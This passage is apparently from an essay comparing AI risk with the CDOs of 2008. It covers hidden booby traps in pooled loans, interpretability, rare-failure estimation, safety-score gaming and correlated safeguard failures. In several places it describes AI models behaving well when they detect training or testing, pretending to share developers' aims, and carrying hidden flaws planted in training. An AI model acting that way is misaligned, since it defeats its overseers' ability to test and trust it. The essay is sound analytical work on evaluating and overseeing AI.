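The third premise is therefore better supported than the first. An investor in 2006 who did not understand CDOs could have hired someone who did. Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, that trust in experts normally lets a society understand more than any one of its members does. AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, disrupt that arrangement, and Brunnermeier calls them "qualitatively different from previous innovations". The experts who built a neural network can describe how they trained it but often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer.

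### How a seller could hide bad loans in full view

Brunnermeier had earlier helped to show, in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012), that some facts about CDOs might be impossible for any expert to discover. The paper starts from George Akerlof's "lemons" problem. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad but buyers do not, so buyers offer an average price, the owners of good cars withdraw, and the market may collapse. Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a CDO can ease the problem, because a bank that sells the senior tranche and keeps the riskier one gives buyers a reason to believe that its loans are good.

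Arora and colleagues consider a bank that sells many CDOs, rather than one as in DeMarzo's model, and sorts its loans into classes by features such as the borrower's location and credit score. Some classes are worthless, and only the bank knows which. If the bank spreads the loans at random, every CDO gets a few bad ones and the safety margins absorb the losses, so the bank makes more money by concentrating the bad loans in some of the CDOs.

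Suppose each CDO contains 400 loans from different classes, a good loan has an even chance of defaulting, and the CDO pays a fixed sum unless more than 230 loans default. If all the loans are good, about 200 default, with a standard deviation of 10, and the CDO fails about 0.1% of the time. If 60 of the loans are instead certain to default, it fails about half the time. The safety margin is small compared with the whole pool, so a modest number of bad loans concentrated in one CDO can use it up. Arora and colleagues call the group of CDOs that receives the extra bad loans a "booby trap".

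The buyers can see which classes go into which CDO. This information forms a network with a dot for every class, a dot for every CDO, and a line wherever a CDO contains a loan from a class. A booby trap is a set of classes and a set of CDOs with more lines between them than chance would produce. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set and refuse to buy if one looked suspicious. But there are about 10²⁷ ways to pick 20 classes out of 200, and the number grows exponentially as the market gets larger. Unless a much faster method exists, a real buyer can't tell an honest deal from a rigged one. In some versions of the model, the buyer can't prove tampering even after the losses occur.

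This happens even though the buyers know the correct probabilities and every transaction is public. It doesn't depend on the agencies' bad inputs, which did so much damage in the actual crisis.

The size of the harm depends on the contract. The shorter magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* says that derivatives can make the lemons problem worse than selling the loans directly. The longer paper shows that this holds for all-or-nothing contracts like the one above. With ordinary tranches, the buyer loses less than on the loans themselves. If honest pooling would cut the loss to roughly 1% of the loss on the loans, an undetectable trap could push it back up to roughly 10%. These figures leave out constants that could matter considerably in a market of realistic size. The gap between honest and rigged pooling is wider for CDOs-squared,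 because honest pooling brings the loss close to zero.

The result assumes, among other things, that the bank knows which classes are bad while the buyers don't, and that loans in different classes default independently, which American mortgages in 2007 did not. There is also no evidence that a bank ever rigged a CDO this way, and Arora and colleagues concede that historical records may not allow anyone to check. Sellers had little need to, because the rating agencies ran simple simulations that did not look for such patterns, and cruder methods could work. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had let a hedge fund help choose the mortgages for a CDO called Abacus while the fund was betting against it. Two European banks lost almost $1 billion on Abacus.

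The remaining assumption is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random network from one with a planted dense part. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* reports an early objection that computers often solve problems that are hard in theory, because the theory concerns the worst case. The post replies that the CDO result, like cryptography, assumes that typical, randomly generated examples are hard, not just the worst cases.

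Nobody has proved the assumption, but research from 2026 still treats closely related assumptions as sound. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds an encryption scheme partly on the difficulty of detecting a small planted clique, a group of dots that are all joined to one another. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) offers better methods for cliques of about the square root of the network's size, but retains the conjecture that much smaller ones are infeasible to detect. The evidence is less reassuring for larger planted groups. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) studies a range in which theorists expect noticing a dense part to be easier than locating it. A suspicious buyer only has to notice the dense part, so the CDO result needs the stronger assumption that even noticing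 it is infeasible.

Cryptographers have proved comparable results for neural networks, showing that whoever trains a network can hide a flaw that no feasible inspection will find. Full disclosure may therefore fail to protect either the buyer of a CDO or the user of a network. Arora and colleagues found a better solution for their simple market by redesigning the contracts so that the seller gains nothing from tampering.

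### Whether understanding would have prevented the losses

The second premise conflicts with the evidence MacKenzie and Spears gathered from quants who criticized the Gaussian copula but kept using it. If lack of understanding caused the disaster, the people who understood the model should have been able to prevent it.

After the crash, O'Neil went to work for RiskMetrics, Li's old firm, which sold estimates of how likely a given tranche was to collapse. Hedge funds examined the figures closely and called when they found a mistake. O'Neil remembers that the big banks bought the same analysis but showed little interest in the results. She blames this on banks judging traders by their profits divided by the risk they took. A report that raised the estimated risk of a large holding could cost a trader hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonus. This is one person's recollection, but if it is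 accurate, the banks had reasons not to want the explanation they had paid for.

A defender of the argument can improve its premise by saying that the banks understood the formula but not the loans. But some teams did examine the loans, and their findings did not always change what their firms did. The corresponding worry for AI, which better explanations would not fix, is that researchers find a fault inside a network but the people who decide on its release never hear of it or would lose money by acting on it.

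### What interpretability can explain

Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing explanations by studying a network's internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set the goal of reliably detecting most of a model's problems by 2027. He also pointed out that opacity already keeps AI out of some work, including mortgage decisions, where the law requires lenders to explain a refusal.

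A neuron in a neural network is a small unit that combines many inputs into one number. On the standard view, a single neuron often represents several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across many neurons, where each pattern represents one concept, rather than examine neurons one at a time.

Labelling the concepts these patterns represent does not explain how the network combines them to produce an answer. Similarly, an investor who knew the exact default risk of every loan in a pool could not have priced the senior tranche without also knowing how the defaults were related.

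An explanation also has to be short enough for someone to use. Sarkar argues that anything less than a full list of weights and internal values loses information, and that because people can absorb only so much, explanations of larger models must leave out more. A AAA rating was an extreme case, reducing thousands of loans to three letters. Some popular methods ignore the network's internals and fit a simpler model to its behaviour. Critics object that the simpler model may not work the same way as the network. A convincing but false explanation could do as much harm as a bad rating.

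Sarkar doubts that explanation should come first. For centuries astronomers predicted the planets' movements very accurately with a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Neurologists who tried out an AI system for assessing multiple sclerosis learned its strengths and quirks, as they would with a brain scanner. Explanations cost money to develop and run, and most uses of AI are too mundane to justify the expense. Sarkar expects customers to keep choosing cheaper or more capable models over ones they can understand.

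This is a good argument for using an unexplained network to correct spelling. It is weaker for the high-stakes uses that the CDO comparison is about, where Sarkar agrees that explanation is key, and he notes that the same general-purpose model may do both kinds of work. The astronomers could also compare their predictions with the sky on any clear night, whereas CDO buyers relying on a rating that implied one default in 500 over ten years had almost nothing to check until the losses came.

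## Ratings, test scores and failures that happen together

The fourth premise is that neural networks are dangerous in the same way as CDOs. An organisation could run into serious trouble with a network without repeating any of the mistakes of 2008, so the premise holds only if the same mechanisms cause harm in both cases. Finance offers three: data from calm periods, a score that people optimise for, and errors that coincide.

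### Data from calm times

The rating agencies estimated mortgage defaults using data from years when house prices almost always rose. Their estimates may have been accurate for those years, but they were a poor guide to defaults in a slump. Machine learning developers can make the same error, because a network learns from past examples and they often test it on more examples of the same kind.

*Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) describes the problem for networks that price options. Market history provides only one sequence of prices, and crises are rare in it. A network that keeps its total error low can therefore do well in quiet markets and badly in turbulent ones, even if its data include some turbulence. Cohen and colleagues also think biased data harm such networks more than they harm hand-written models, although the rating agencies' models were hand-written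 and still failed.

An AI system can perform well on average and still cause rare disasters. Suppose a system causes serious harm once in every million uses. A test of 10,000 uses has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but if people use the system a million times a day, it will cause serious harm about once a day. As a rule of thumb, if a test of n uses finds no failures, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 in this example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because in both cases testers would almost always observe no failures.

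Developers look for rare failures with red teams, people who search for inputs that make a system misbehave, and then train the system until those inputs no longer cause harm. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the limits of this approach. Ordinary users may stumble on inputs that the red team never tried, and attackers may search harder than it did. A capable system might also behave well whenever it detects signs of training.

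ARC wants to estimate the probability of a disaster from a network's internal workings, without finding an input that causes one. In one of its examples, a disaster requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This calculation assumes the features are independent, the same assumption that makes a CDO's senior tranche look too safe. If one unusual input could activate all 20 features, the true probability might be vastly higher.

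ARC starts by assuming independence, then looks for structure in the network that would correct that assumption. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a later version of the method sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% of the true value when they were 100 times too small to measure by sampling with similar computing effort. The networks in that experiment were untrained and had random weights. The method starts from a bell-curve approximation of the network's internal activity, and ARC expects departures from that approximation to matter much more in trained networks.

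Other researchers have made more progress by building tests that provoke rare behaviour. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, and search nearby for prompts that produce even more extreme ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the probability that a random prompt passes all three is 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 queries could be enough to estimate how often a model produces an excessively long answer. They tested the method on ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

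An AI developer can put the actual system in an artificial situation and watch what it does, thousands of times if necessary. Nobody could test mortgages this way, because it would have meant lowering house prices across the United States to see how many borrowers defaulted.

Repeated testing solves the shortage of trials, but the situation tested still has to resemble real use. Eshra and colleagues' prompts are strings of word fragments from another model's vocabulary, and their estimates changed substantially when they used a different vocabulary. They warn against reading the results as failure rates in ordinary use. Developers also cannot construct a situation they have not thought of.

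### A number that people optimise for

A AAA rating reduced a complicated security to one grade, and issuers learned to build pools that would earn it. AI developers have similar reasons to aim for a high score on a safety test or a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). A high score helps sell the model, and customers rarely repeat the test.

Safety scores can be badly misleading even without deliberate gaming. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, freely available models 313 harmful requests, including one for help writing a deceptive email to obtain someone's banking details. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model choosing the most likely word at each step, as many safety tests do. Then they let the model vary its wording and collected 10,000 answers to each request. A separate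 model judged which answers were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If each request got 10,000 answers, a judge that mislabeled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would wrongly flag about 63% of requests. But the actual judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably explain only a small part of the 74% it flagged for Llama-3.1-8B.

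Few users will make the same request 10,000 times, though an attacker could easily do so with a computer program. The single-answer score is accurate for what it measures, but it is misleading to read 1.6% as the share of requests on which the model is unsafe. A developer who trains a model only to improve that score also has little reason to reduce harmful answers that almost never appear in the test. CDO issuers similarly chose assets that were riskier than their ratings implied, but a developer may end up with a model riskier than its score implies without noticing.

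Issuers could adapt a pool of loans to a rating agency's model, but borrowers did not start paying their mortgages more punctually while the agency was assessing the pool. AI models, by contrast, sometimes write that they are being tested. For example, a newer model might submit malicious code to a software project less often than an older model in the same test, but write more often that it is being tested.

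The lower rate of attacks alone does not show whether the newer model is safer or behaves better because it recognises the test. A model that recognises a test might still act the same way outside it. But recognition weakens the advantage of constructed tests and makes AI a harder case than CDOs in this respect, because making a test more extreme may also make it easier to recognise.

Testers' independence matters in both fields. Issuers paid the agencies that rated their CDOs and could switch to another agency if they disliked a rating. AI companies also choose their outside evaluators. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that have tested leading companies' models, need a company's cooperation to examine a model before release.

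These evaluators have a weaker commercial motive for leniency than the rating agencies had, at least where nobody needs their approval to sell a model. But they have less power than bank examiners, who have legal authority and whose inspections the bank cannot end. An evaluator who works by agreement depends on the company's consent. If the company can also withhold some of the evidence from the published report, outsiders have to take part of the evaluator's judgment on trust, much as CDO buyers did with a rating.

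### Safeguards that fail together

AI developers usually combine several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and monitor its use, hoping that one safeguard will catch what another misses. The value of this approach, like that of a senior tranche, depends on how strongly failures are correlated.

Suppose three safeguards each miss 5% of dangers. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same danger with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Now suppose that 2% of dangers fall in a blind spot that the three safeguards share. Each still misses 5% in total, 2 points from the shared blind spot and 3 from its own weaknesses. All three miss the 2% in the blind spot, and their separate weaknesses add only about 0.003%. The combined system misses about 160 times as many dangers as the first calculation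 suggested, although no safeguard's individual score has changed. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would hardly help, because it would miss the same 2%.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33%, and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where it would give 13%.

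Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best models from several suppliers may therefore provide less independence than buyers hope.

Some of this agreement may have causes other than a flaw that the models share. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than random guessing implies. And if the answer key is wrong on a question, accurate models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which could explain some of the extra agreement among the best models.

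The effects are clearer in the same work's hiring simulation, which used real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked the applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error, but an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected was much less likely to be interviewed elsewhere than one would expect with 20 employers.

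Shared errors also distort the scores that models give one another. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades another's answers, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. It therefore tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. A developer who uses one AI model to check another may be measuring how often the two agree more than how often the checked model is right.

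In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask the same question about alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. They compare seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods fit easily into current training: learning from human ratings of a model's answers, learning from another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. All three could fail if a model only pretended to share its developers' aims, or if judging an answer was about as hard as producing it. They share three other weaknesses, including that good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations, which could make six of the seven methods fail.

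Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument rather than by measuring failure rates, and they call their analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in one place. In their summary, they mark iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, as safe from deceptive models, but in their discussion they say it might be vulnerable. Even so, the analysis gives good reason to doubt that several methods that need few resources will provide several independent protections.

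A developer can look for safeguards with different weaknesses. A CDO manager had no equivalent option, because every American mortgage depended to some extent on the American housing market. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with methods that alter a network's internal representations. They argue that each covers most of the other's weaknesses. However, they knew of no leading general-purpose model that used debate, and it is harder to persuade a company racing its competitors to adopt more expensive safeguards.

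Developers can also measure some of the overlap between their safeguards' failures in advance by giving every safeguard the same difficult cases and counting how many get past all of them, whereas the rating agencies had hardly any data on joint defaults. But this test covers only the dangers that someone has thought to include, and a blind spot the safeguards share is most harmful when the danger is one that nobody has tested.

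### From shared models to bank rules

In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey warned that the financial system could become more fragile if many firms adopted deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, and relied on similar data and model designs. They also expected existing regulation to fall short because it dated from an earlier generation of data analysis. Gensler was then at MIT and later chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

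By autumn 2026 regulators were treating AI as a present concern. In September, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general had asked Congress to act while federal banking agencies were leaving AI agents out of their guidance. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with regulators' efforts to contain the growing risks.

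The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main American guidance on models, in 2011. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers conventional statistical models and AI, except for generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. It excludes them because they are new and changing fast. The guidance can therefore apply to a neural network that scores loan applications, but not to a chatbot or an AI agent that makes payments. Banks face no penalty for ignoring the guidance itself, and the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

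The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", a critical review by people with expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed. Before 2008, many quants had the expertise but not the standing. Under the guidance, banks should also consider risks that affect several models at once, such as reliance on the same data or assumptions. This would help a bank find a weakness shared by its own models, but a bank working alone could miss one shared by the whole industry.

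Independent validation is harder for a neural network than for Li's formula. Under the guidance, validators should examine a model's design and compare its outputs with what later happened. Where the theory is hard to assess, it suggests using interpretability methods or comparing the model with others. Kim and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about comparing models, since a comparison cannot reveal an error that both models make. A supplier may also keep its code and training data secret from the bank.

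The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. It tells examiners to consider what an AI system can do if it fails, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple agent with permission to start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework sets no new requirements for banks.

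In a stress test, a bank assumes a crisis and calculates its losses, rather than estimating how likely the crisis is. International bank rules also require some risk calculations to use data from periods of market stress, so that calm years don't dominate the result. An AI developer could similarly assume that one safeguard has failed, or that a model has recognised that it is being tested, and find out how much harm the remaining safeguards would prevent.

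Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's results change when its inputs change. In 2013, Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing, in which an auditor also asks who chose the assumptions, whether anyone understated the uncertainty, and whether the model answers the right question. For a CDO, this would have meant asking why a subprime mortgage security should have the same correlation as a company's bond. For an AI safety score, it could begin with the wording of the questions. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking wording changes could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a score from one wording should come with the range of scores from other wordings.
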